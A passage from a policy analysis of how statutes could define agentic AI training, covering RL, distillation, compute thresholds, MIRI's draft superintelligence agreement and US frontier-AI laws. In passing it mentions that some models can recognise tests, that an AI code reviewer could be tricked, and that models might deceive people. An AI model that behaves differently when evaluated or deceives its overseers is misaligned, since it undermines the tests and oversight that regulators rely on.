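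Moonshot, another Chinese company, followed the same pattern with a newer and larger model. *Kimi K3* (2026) emphasises RL in its account of post-training, and third-party notes on it list supervised training, nine RL specialists and on-policy distillation from several teachers. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot reports 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, just below the 88.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

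For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers used RL to train five specialist models, then merged their parameters directly, which took a few minutes. They used a final round of supervised training to fix the remaining weaknesses. Merging is arithmetic on models that are already trained, so a rule about training might not cover it.

Developers can transfer the effects of RL without changing the main model. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes training a "soft prompt", a set of 256 numerical vectors that a model processes along with the user's request. In 23 tests of mathematics, code and agent tasks, on models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, the prompt gave a model without RL training at least 88% of the improvement that RL had produced in the teacher model. A declaration rule would have to specify whether training a soft prompt counts as training the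 model.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and the K2-Horizon team all ran RL. A duty to declare it would cover all three if it applied to every model a developer trains, including those it never releases, but could miss them if it applied only to the last training stage of the released model. A statute could solve this by counting the training of any teacher or merged component as part of the final model's training.

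That solution is less practical when the teacher belongs to another company. Xiao and colleagues knew that GPT-5 had produced their examples but could not inspect how OpenAI had trained it. Lawmakers could instead cover distilled models explicitly, as New York did in a clause it later deleted.

### What RL still adds

The best argument for naming RL is that it may be the main source of new agentic ability. *CoT-Proxy* calls it "the main route to long-horizon agents" and describes supervised training on a stronger model's work as a cheaper alternative when such a model exists. If that is right, a rule naming RL would cover the developers who extend what agents can do. The developers it missed would mainly be those copying stronger models.

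*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) cast doubt on whether RL enables a model to solve short problems it couldn't solve before. The paper used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the original model can solve the same problems given enough attempts, RL has made it more reliable without extending its range. The paper concluded that RL was limited in this way, whereas distillation from R1 taught a smaller model new patterns of reasoning.

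*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite for multi-step tasks. The RL-trained models kept outperforming the originals as the number of attempts increased. The result held for three RL algorithms and several types of model, including one that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. RL can therefore add something even after distillation, at least in models of the size tested (mostly 4 to 8 billion parameters).

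Task length may explain the difference. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each step right on a 20-step task that requires every step to be right. It will complete the task in about 0.08% of attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is only about 18%. If RL raises its reliability at each step to 95%, it will succeed in about 36% of single attempts. On long tasks, better reliability can look much like a new ability, and a regulator would have reason to care about either.

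Developers can combine on-policy distillation with RL. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) found that distillation followed by RL gave better final results than RL alone or supervised training followed by RL. Distillation also takes much less compute once a teacher exists. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats figures from Alibaba's report on Qwen3, in which on-policy distillation took 1,800 chip-hours to reach a good AIME score and RL took 17,920. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

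### How much computation RL uses

RL's share of training computation varies widely between developers. RL took about 63% of the chip time that Reflection AI spent on Beam's pre-training and RL combined. Cursor, which makes coding software, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more computation for RL than for pre-training, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) by the marketing agency Digital Applied. In *K2-Horizon*, by contrast, pre-training took most of the computation. RL took 4.7 of the 13.3 days of post-training for its largest model, though this understates RL's chip time because the developers trained several specialist models at once.

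RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or in operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pre-training and supervised training but only 5% to 20% in RL, where they spend much of their time generating attempts. If both stages of Beam's training used the same type of chip, the midpoints of these ranges would turn RL's 63% share of chip-hours into about 46% of FLOP. The full ranges allow anything from roughly 20% to 70%. A rule covering RL "above half of training compute" could therefore include Beam if compute is measured in chip-hours but exclude it if compute is measured in FLOP.

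A fixed minimum amount of RL computation would be clearer, but it would soon be outdated as training grows more efficient. Epoch AI says in another article that there is little public data on how RL scales and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3.

### Three ways to word the rule

A statute could define agentic training by its algorithm, by its data and environment, or by its purpose. The following wordings are illustrations:

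- **Algorithm:** training that adjusts a model according to a reward for its own attempts at tasks.
- **Data and environment:** training on records of tool use over many steps, or in an environment where the model uses tools in this way.
- **Purpose:** training intended to improve a model's ability to complete tasks that require many steps and tools.

| Model | Algorithm | Data and environment | Purpose |
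|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Covered | Mostly not, since its tasks were single questions | Doubtful, since the aim was reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's examples | Not covered | Mostly not | Doubtful |
| LIMI | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| AgentFounder-30B | Not covered | Covered if artificial records count | Covered |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists covered, final model doubtful | Covered | Covered |
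| K2-Horizon (largest model) | Specialists covered, merged model doubtful | Covered | Covered |

The definition by algorithm does not cover LIMI or AgentFounder, but it does cover R1, whose developers were mainly teaching it to reason. Its advantage is that an inspector can check training code for a reward. Adding distillation to the definition would bring in LIMI, but the term needs limits. The K2-Horizon team used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text in pre-training, so a clause on "training with the outputs of another model" would also cover ordinary pre-training. A draft international agreement on superintelligence takes the opposite approach and lists the techniques developers may use.

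The data-and-environment wording fits the agent recipes much better, and an inspector can look at the files and software involved. It would have to cover invented records, because many of the tool calls in AgentFounder's data were never executed. It would also have to allow small amounts of tool-use data, since web text contains some records of people and programs using tools. And it can't cover agentic skill that comes from other training. R1's training concentrated on reasoning, although its supervised data included some software engineering. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model.

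Purpose comes closest to what lawmakers want to know, and the published recipes make it easy to establish. Su and colleagues put "Scaling Agents" in their title, and the K2-Horizon team says it designed its models for agentic tasks. If a company were less open about its aims, the authority would need other evidence, such as the tests the company used to judge progress or the environments it paid for. DeepSeek, for example, runs hundreds of thousands of isolated virtual computers at once on a single cluster for agent training and testing, which would be hard to explain by any other purpose. The statute should refer to "a purpose" of the training, not its "main purpose", because developers of general models pursue many aims in one run.

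The purpose and data wordings would work well together. The statute could define agentic training by its purpose and list RL on long tasks, records of tool use and simulated workplaces as evidence of that purpose. Naming RL as one example would make it clear that the most obvious cases are covered, without excluding training that achieves the same thing by other means.

Either wording would cover many small projects, including student work, unless the law set a minimum size. The recipes show no obvious place to set that minimum. LIMI's 78 records averaged 42,400 tokens, about 3.3 million in total, while AgentFounder's extra stage used about 90,000 times as many. A minimum based on the amount of agent data would exclude LIMI, even though LIMI gained 28 points on AgencyBench.

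A compute threshold would not help much. AgentFounder's base model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, AgentFounder's extra training stage took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the common American threshold of 10^26. Lawmakers could instead exempt models below a certain level of ability, but developers would then have to measure that ability, so the rule would depend partly on test scores.

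## The draft superintelligence agreement that permits only listed techniques

A rule that names techniques covers only those its drafters thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has drafted an international agreement that would instead let developers use only the techniques on an official list above a certain amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, contains the full text. A shorter version, without the agreement's articles, appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference.

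The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and form its first Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would handle daily operations. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist. A ban on large training runs also goes far beyond a duty to declare them. But the draft includes a reporting rule for runs that are neither exempt nor banned, and this rule uses all three kinds of trigger. Whether developers must report a run depends on how much computation it uses, and whether a reported run may go ahead depends on its techniques. A run that inspectors have already approved can still be halted because of the model's capabilities.

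### The training rules

A developer could carry out any training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would have to report the run and wait for approval before starting. The agreement would ban anything larger. For post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues reason that governments could not stop people running those models but could stop large modifications to them.

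The draft's definition of a training run covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, RL and self-play. A developer therefore could not avoid reporting a run by relabelling RL as supervised training, or even by actually switching to supervised training. The definition excludes prompting and other methods that don't change the parameters, so improving an AI's scaffolding would not count as a training run.

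The report must contain all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an AI Technique Whitelist, which the Technical Body maintains. During the run, the developer may make small changes from a set that the Technical Body has approved in advance, and must report each one. A company that changed its mix of RL tasks five times, as Reflection AI did on Beam, would have to foresee most of its changes or risk a delay.

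The Technical Body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP.

Nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence, so the draft's thresholds are deliberately cautious guesses. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. MIRI also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and assumes that the agreement would take one or two years to come into force. After two years at that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote, which is more than R1 used. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year unless something also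 slows the improvement of training methods, which is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as training.

### A week on sixteen chips

The agreement would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. One H100 has a rated speed of 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit number format. In a week, 16 of them could therefore perform

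16 × 990 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is just short of the reporting threshold. They would reach it after 7.3 days.

No real training run keeps its chips at their full rated speed. Scher and colleagues arrive at the same 7.3 days by assuming 50% utilisation in an 8-bit format, in which the chip works twice as fast. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer could not halve its total by switching formats. In the 16-bit format, lower utilisation lengthens the time in proportion:

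| Share of rated speed (16-bit) | Time to 10^22 FLOP (report) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (general ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 50% | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 20% | 37 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 5% | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years |

The last two rows match the range that Epoch AI assumes for RL. A developer could spend between one and five months on RL with 16 chips before having to report. By then it would have done no more training than a faster developer does in a week, because the threshold is measured in operations rather than days. But an inspector who knew only that 16 chips had been running for a month could not tell whether the developer had crossed the threshold.

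Clusters of this size are also exempt from monitoring, so the duty relies heavily on honest reporting at the lower threshold. Scher and colleagues concede that people could reach 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips. They are more confident about the 10^24 limit because few projects would wait two years or more for a single run.

Some effective agentic training would fall below the reporting threshold. AgentFounder's extra training stage took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the amount that requires a report. One pass through LIMI's 78 records would take at most about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, counting all 355 billion of the model's parameters. The draft also has no rule for adding successive post-training runs together, so a developer could split a larger project into several runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. MIRI acknowledges that the counting rules need more work.

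### How a permitted list changes relabeling

Developers can avoid an ordinary method-based trigger by relabeling their methods, because whatever the law doesn't name is exempt. Under a permitted list, an unfamiliar description leads to a refusal, so developers have a reason to explain their methods in terms the inspectors recognise. The regulator also no longer has to predict what developers will invent.

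DeepSeek's V4 replaced its final RL stage with on-policy distillation, a change that a rule naming only RL could have missed. A permitted list that did not yet include on-policy distillation would have blocked the run until the authority examined the technique and decided whether to add it. The authority would therefore have learned about the change before training began, which is the information a method-based declaration duty is meant to provide.

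In their notes on definitions, Scher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of prohibited lists. They warn that if an agreement banned only machine learning, researchers might develop other kinds of AI that it didn't cover. The case for permitted lists is clearest when a regulator can't reliably tell harmless things from dangerous ones. Scher (2026) makes this argument about models in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Because it is hard to prove that a given model could not carry out banned research, he suggests that monitored chips might run only approved models. The same reasoning applies to training techniques. A permitted list blocks all the unknown techniques that a prohibited list would allow, including the harmless ones.

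The list would also help inspectors detect secret research. MIRI expects it to include algorithms that existed before the agreement, so a newer one in a developer's code would be evidence that somebody had broken the research rules. Scher describes a group that invents a better training method on a small hidden cluster and then wants to use it on a large one. Large clusters are monitored, so a review of the training code could expose the method. The group could still use the method on its hidden chips.

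### Old names for new techniques

A permitted list still gives developers an incentive to relabel, but they now gain by presenting a new technique as an old one. Suppose a company modifies an RL algorithm so that a model learns twice as fast from long tasks, and describes the result as "reinforcement learning", which is on the list. The inspectors can see the modification in the code, but they must still decide whether it is a version of the listed technique or a new one, and the draft contains no test for this.

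How much a list of permitted techniques restricts developers depends on how broad its entries are. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A list written before its invention would have permitted it if one entry had been "neural networks trained by gradient descent". If the list had specified every detail of the approved networks, developers would have needed permission for trivial adjustments. Someone would have to choose a level of detail for each kind of method the draft covers, including network designs, optimisers, data generation and ways of dividing work among chips. New combinations of existing techniques are also difficult to handle. AgentFounder's extra training stage, for example, produced a much better agent by combining two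 existing techniques, next-token prediction and the generation of artificial text.

This is less of a problem for a regulator than the usual form of relabeling. Under an ordinary method-based trigger, the authority may never see the relabeled training. Under the draft agreement, the company has already handed over its code and data, because it must report training above the compute threshold whatever technique it uses. Both sides therefore have the evidence they are arguing about. The list only determines what happens after the company reports.

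### A listed technique for an unlisted purpose

If the list admits the methods that existed before the agreement, it will probably include RL on long tasks, supervised training on records of tool use, and distillation. It would therefore do little to identify agentic training. A company that used an RL algorithm to improve a model's answers to medical questions would pass the check on technique, and so would a company that used the same algorithm to train a model to run a business for months without supervision.

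The difference would be visible in the data and the training environment. Inspectors receive the data, and the notes to the draft suggest the Technical Body could check whether a developer is training a model for a specifically dangerous task, such as automating AI research. But the training article itself does not list permitted purposes, so a developer with approved methods would not know which aims might lead to a refusal.

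To fill this gap, Scher suggests that an agreement might, for example, cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The first condition would limit the material a model could learn the skill from, and the second would rule out a model that had learned it anyway. A similar rule for agents might limit records of tool use and set a maximum score on long tasks. Both limits would be hard to set. Scher warns that improvements in data may be hard to define, and that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

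For a declaration duty, the simpler solution is a form that requires developers to state both the technique and the purpose of a training run. Their answers would distinguish the medical model from the business agent, and the authority could compare the stated purpose with the data.

### Where capability comes in

The draft first limits training by computation, measured in FLOP, and considers capability later. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the resulting model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. MIRI adds that by the time they are known, it may be impossible to contain a dangerous system.

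During a reported run, the Technical Body can ask for intermediate versions of the model. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause the run until it considers continuing safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs. The draft specifies no test or score for ordering a pause. This prevents developers from aiming just below a known limit, but it also means they can't know in advance what would stop a run. That much discretion would be hard to accept in an ordinary trigger, because developers need to know whether a duty applies to them. It makes more sense here, because the developer has already reported the run and officials are deciding whether to intervene. A low test score could still falsely reassure officials.

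The Technical Body can also test finished models and use the results to adjust the FLOP thresholds. For example, it could lower a threshold if models trained with 10^23 FLOP became much more capable from one year to the next. Scher proposes using such tests to detect secret research too, since an unexplained improvement would suggest that someone had found a better method. He would treat that result only as a reason to investigate, partly because some models can recognise tests and partly because nobody can predict precisely how capable a model should be after a given amount of training.

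The research rules rely on capability in a more troublesome way. They restrict improvements to general-purpose AI training that would "significantly increase model capabilities" towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed. They also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, and methods for training across scattered sites that would help developers avoid monitoring. The Technical Body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

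Defining research by its effect avoids having to name every technique, but it requires predicting that effect, and Scher and colleagues say nobody can make that kind of prediction about training. A researcher often has to try an idea to learn whether it saves computation, and some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher says the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. He suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance, mainly so that nobody breaks the rules by accident.

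Small experiments would also be very hard to find. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which estimated that developers had produced about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the reporting threshold. The whitelist partly makes up for this weakness, because checking whether a method is on a list is much easier than predicting what it will do.

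### The earlier draft had no list

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version set the same three FLOP limits and also required developers to report training code before a run, but it had no whitelist.

| | Earlier treaty draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
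| Permitted techniques | No list | Only listed techniques above 10^22 FLOP |
| If officials do not reply | The developer may start after 30 days, unless they extend the review | The developer may not start without written approval |
| Who governs | A 15-member council, mostly by majority vote | The United States and China at first, by consensus |
| Who sees information about lawful runs | The new international agency | The Technical Body and the American and Chinese governments |

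The notes to the earlier draft describe its middle band as requiring "reporting but not approval", although officials could refuse a run if they did not get enough access to the data. That band is thus much closer to a declaration duty. A developer using a new technique would have told the agency and could have gone ahead if the agency did nothing for 30 days. Officials who objected to the technique would have had to show that it broke the research rules, which depend on predicted effects. The whitelist moved that burden to the developer, but it also turned the reporting rule into a licensing scheme.

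A national law could keep the list without requiring a licence. Developers using listed techniques might file a short declaration, while those using anything else would have to describe the method in full and wait 30 days. If officials did not respond in that time, the developer could proceed, as in the earlier draft. Giving a technique an unlisted name would lead to more questions and some delay, which removes most of the benefit of relabeling, and officials could not block a technique simply by failing to consider it.

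### Objections

One objection to the agreement is that it creates a committee to decide which research people may do, and the committee could easily draw the line badly or give in to pressure. Scher and colleagues reply with procedural safeguards. Every member country would have a representative in the division that sets the research boundaries, and researchers could ask it for a ruling. The head of the Technical Body could change the boundaries immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would both have to agree before the rules could be loosened, which offers some protection against commercial pressure. These safeguards give little guidance on how to decide what to restrict, and Scher treats that question as outside the scope of his later paper.

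Another objection is that a list of existing techniques would freeze progress. MIRI largely accepts this, saying in its announcement that the agreement "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities", perhaps for decades. The Technical Body could add techniques to the list, and the exceptions for specific applications would preserve some useful work. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think them necessary here, because continued progress would eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. This defence depends on the danger being as great as they believe. A government that only wanted to know who was training agents could not use this defence to justify stopping harmless new methods.

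Developers would also object to handing over their code and data, which are among their most valuable secrets. The draft allows officials to review both at the training site, requires a log of who has had access to the data, and forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away. Yet the Technical Body must pass information about reported runs to the American and Chinese governments, so a company's main foreign rival might learn something about its methods. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the costs of their plan. Scher later proposed having an AI system review the code and report to inspectors only whether the code broke a rule, such as by using a new training algorithm. Inspectors would then need to know that the system had reviewed the right code and that nobody had tricked it. Under a national declaration duty, only one government would receive the information, and a description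 of the technique might be enough in most cases.

In the United States, the research rules would face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment protects academic research on AI and probably commercial research as well. A rule that stopped researchers from publishing their findings would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think that requiring approval for a model would probably survive, even if the First Amendment covered model development, because the approval process can include procedural protections for the developer. A check on training techniques would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on research into new ones.

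The closest American precedent for the research ban is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

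## US laws and federal drafts from 2023 to 2026

American lawmakers have mostly avoided naming training techniques. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, and all three now use the same training-compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, found the same figure in a bipartisan House draft. None of these laws makes a technique the sole trigger. New York came closest, with a clause on distillation that lasted about three months. In June 2026, the federal government set up a voluntary scheme that instead selects models by a secret test of hacking ability.

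| Law or draft | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data is mainly biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
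| New York RAISE Act, as signed (2025) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distillation from such a model at a cost above $5 million | Lawmakers rewrote it in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | California's definition | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's definition | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | California's definition | Discussion draft in Congress |
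| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | A classified test of hacking ability | In force, but voluntary for developers |

### The order that covered planned training

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on any model above a threshold of 10^26 training operations. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models. In April 2024, Lennart Heim noted in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that no publicly known model had yet reached the threshold.

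The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA. One existing model already appeared to meet it. This clause combined an amount of computation with a type of training data, and lawmakers could do the same for agents by setting a lower threshold for training on records of tool use. If they kept the word "primarily", the rule could miss general models for which agent data is a small share of the training data but accounts for most of their skill as agents. AgentFounder's extra training stage, at about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, would also fall below a threshold of 10^23 if regulators counted it alone.

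President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It had come closer than California's later law to requiring developers to declare training. The California law deals mainly with released models and incidents.

### California's two attempts

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against critical harms such as mass casualties. Critics objected that cheaper computing would bring more models above the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and an amendment added the condition that the computation cost more than $100 million.

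In 2024 the compute and cost conditions set similar thresholds. Heim assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, which he considered optimistic. At 40% of its rated speed, the chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 70 million chip-hours and cost about $126 million. If prices halved, the same run would cost $63 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The cost condition would have limited the number of covered models, but only by exempting new models just as capable as those the bill covered at first.

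SB 1047 had a separate threshold for later training. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a new covered model, while fine-tuning with less would have produced a "covered model derivative". The threshold was very high for its time. If post-training added about 1% to the total, as Heim and Koessler thought usual, a model with 10^26 FLOP of pre-training received about 10^24 FLOP of post-training, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The bill also classed models with post-training changes unrelated to fine-tuning as derivatives. A developer with a very large RL run would therefore have had a reason to use another form of relabeling and argue that RL was not fine-tuning.

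Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether a law should depend on cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Newsom then requested the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, set out to implement its recommendations. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

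SB 53 kept the kind of threshold Newsom had questioned but attached much lighter duties to it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each model they release. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

The law applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A frontier model is a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks, trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because the definition includes "initiated", the law covers a company as soon as it begins a large enough training run.

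Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that later training counts towards a model's compute total. New York has since adopted California's definition. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, the total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. For example, a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of RL has a total of 1.1 × 10^26. This makes it a frontier model, although it would have been exempt if only pre-training counted.

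SB 53 counts RL only by the amount of compute it uses. An operation that helps teach a model to work alone for a week counts the same as one that helps it predict web text. A developer could use a short RL run to turn a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP into an excellent agent, and neither the technique nor the result would bring the model under SB 53.

The wording also leaves some totals uncertain. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist teachers for V4 and distilled them into one model. A strict reader might count only the operations that changed the final model, while another might count the teachers' RL as part of that model's development. If the total includes the original training run, a company that downloads another developer's frontier model and briefly fine-tunes it could end up with a frontier model of its own. SB 1047 set a figure for fine-tuning to address this case, whereas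 the newer definition relies on the word "material".

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The New York State Senate's bill text defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of that size, if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

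The distillation clause named a technique, but it also required a frontier model as the teacher and a minimum cost. An early New York State Senate version of the bill also included capability, defining distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Under that definition, someone would have had to compare the two models' capabilities to know whether distillation had taken place.

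The definition would have become outdated. It covered only supervised techniques, so a developer using on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own attempts, could have called its method RL and stayed outside the clause. This gave developers a reason to label their training as RL, whereas under other rules they might want to label RL as supervised training. The definition also required the teacher to be larger than the student. DeepSeek's specialists for V4 came from the same pre-trained model as the student, so they would probably not have qualified as teachers.

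The cost condition would have excluded the cheapest and most striking cases. On the assumptions used above for SB 1047, $5 million bought about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. At that rate, one training pass through LIMI's 78 records of GPT-5 at work would have cost around $10. The clause could have applied to such a project only if the $5 million included the student model's earlier training, and the wording left this unclear.

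The early version also placed its duties on "large developers", defined as those that had spent over $100 million on computing. A new company that spent $20 million copying a rival's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would therefore have applied mainly to the smaller models that big companies distil from their own larger ones. It closed a gap, because these smaller models can be very capable, but it did not cover copying in general.

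Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her approval memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Lawmakers introduced a bill with the agreed changes on 6 January 2026. It passed its second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

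The governor pressed for the change and negotiated it with the legislature. She wanted more specific obligations, and most of the amendments brought the Act into line with SB 53, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Neither reason is specific to distillation. The distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition disappeared because lawmakers replaced New York's whole definition with California's, which had neither. Matching another state's law may also have been politically attractive, since the White House was then urging Congress to override state AI laws.

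A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer under the amended RAISE Act because of the larger model, but the distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training compute passes 10^26 operations. Under the agreement with Hochul, if an unaffiliated company has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to the memorandum text in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

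Maldonado reports that Illinois's SB 315 follows California's definition. The Great American AI Act draft does too, and would add federal transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. American lawmakers have thus converged on the same numerical threshold largely by copying one another, and Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for that threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that future risks may depend less on the amount of computation than on particular training techniques, "such as certain forms of reinforcement learning". But they expect legislators to find those techniques even harder to identify in advance, which is a reason not to base laws on techniques instead of computation. New York's definition of distillation supports their view, since a change in training methods made it outdated within about a year.

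### Computation first, tests afterwards

Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as an initial filter, not a measure of danger. A developer above it would have to notify the government and have the model evaluated, and the results would help determine what safety measures are appropriate. A model that crosses the threshold but proves harmless would need no restrictions. A law can therefore count computation first and then assess actual risk, although Newsom presented the two as alternatives.

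The filter works only if models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers increase its size, data and computation, but its practical abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic during the development of GPT-3, where scores stayed near zero in smaller models and jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the compute total. This is a good reason to test the models that the filter selects, and also a reason to set the filter low enough to include models with unexpected abilities.

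Transformer defends the filter mainly on cost. A law that had no threshold and depended directly on dangerous capabilities would require every developer to run expensive tests to learn whether it was covered. Large companies could afford this more easily than start-ups, and most of the tests would be run on models that obviously posed no such danger. The article suggests setting the threshold just above the current generation of models and testing everything that crosses it. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the government can raise the threshold for the next generation.

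Under a compute threshold, developers also gain nothing by avoiding tests for dangerous capabilities, because the duty to test applies before anyone knows the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise compute thresholds at length, argue that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would reward companies for not looking for them. A company that never tested whether its model could deceive people would have no result to report.

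For agents, the case for a filter set at the frontier depends on whether new abilities appear first in the largest models. AgentFounder shows that small training runs can add a great deal of agentic skill, but it still trailed OpenAI's Deep Research. Such a filter would probably cover many of the companies that first reach a new level of ability, but a government would learn much less from it about the cheaper agents that follow.

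### Efficiency, distillation and computation at use

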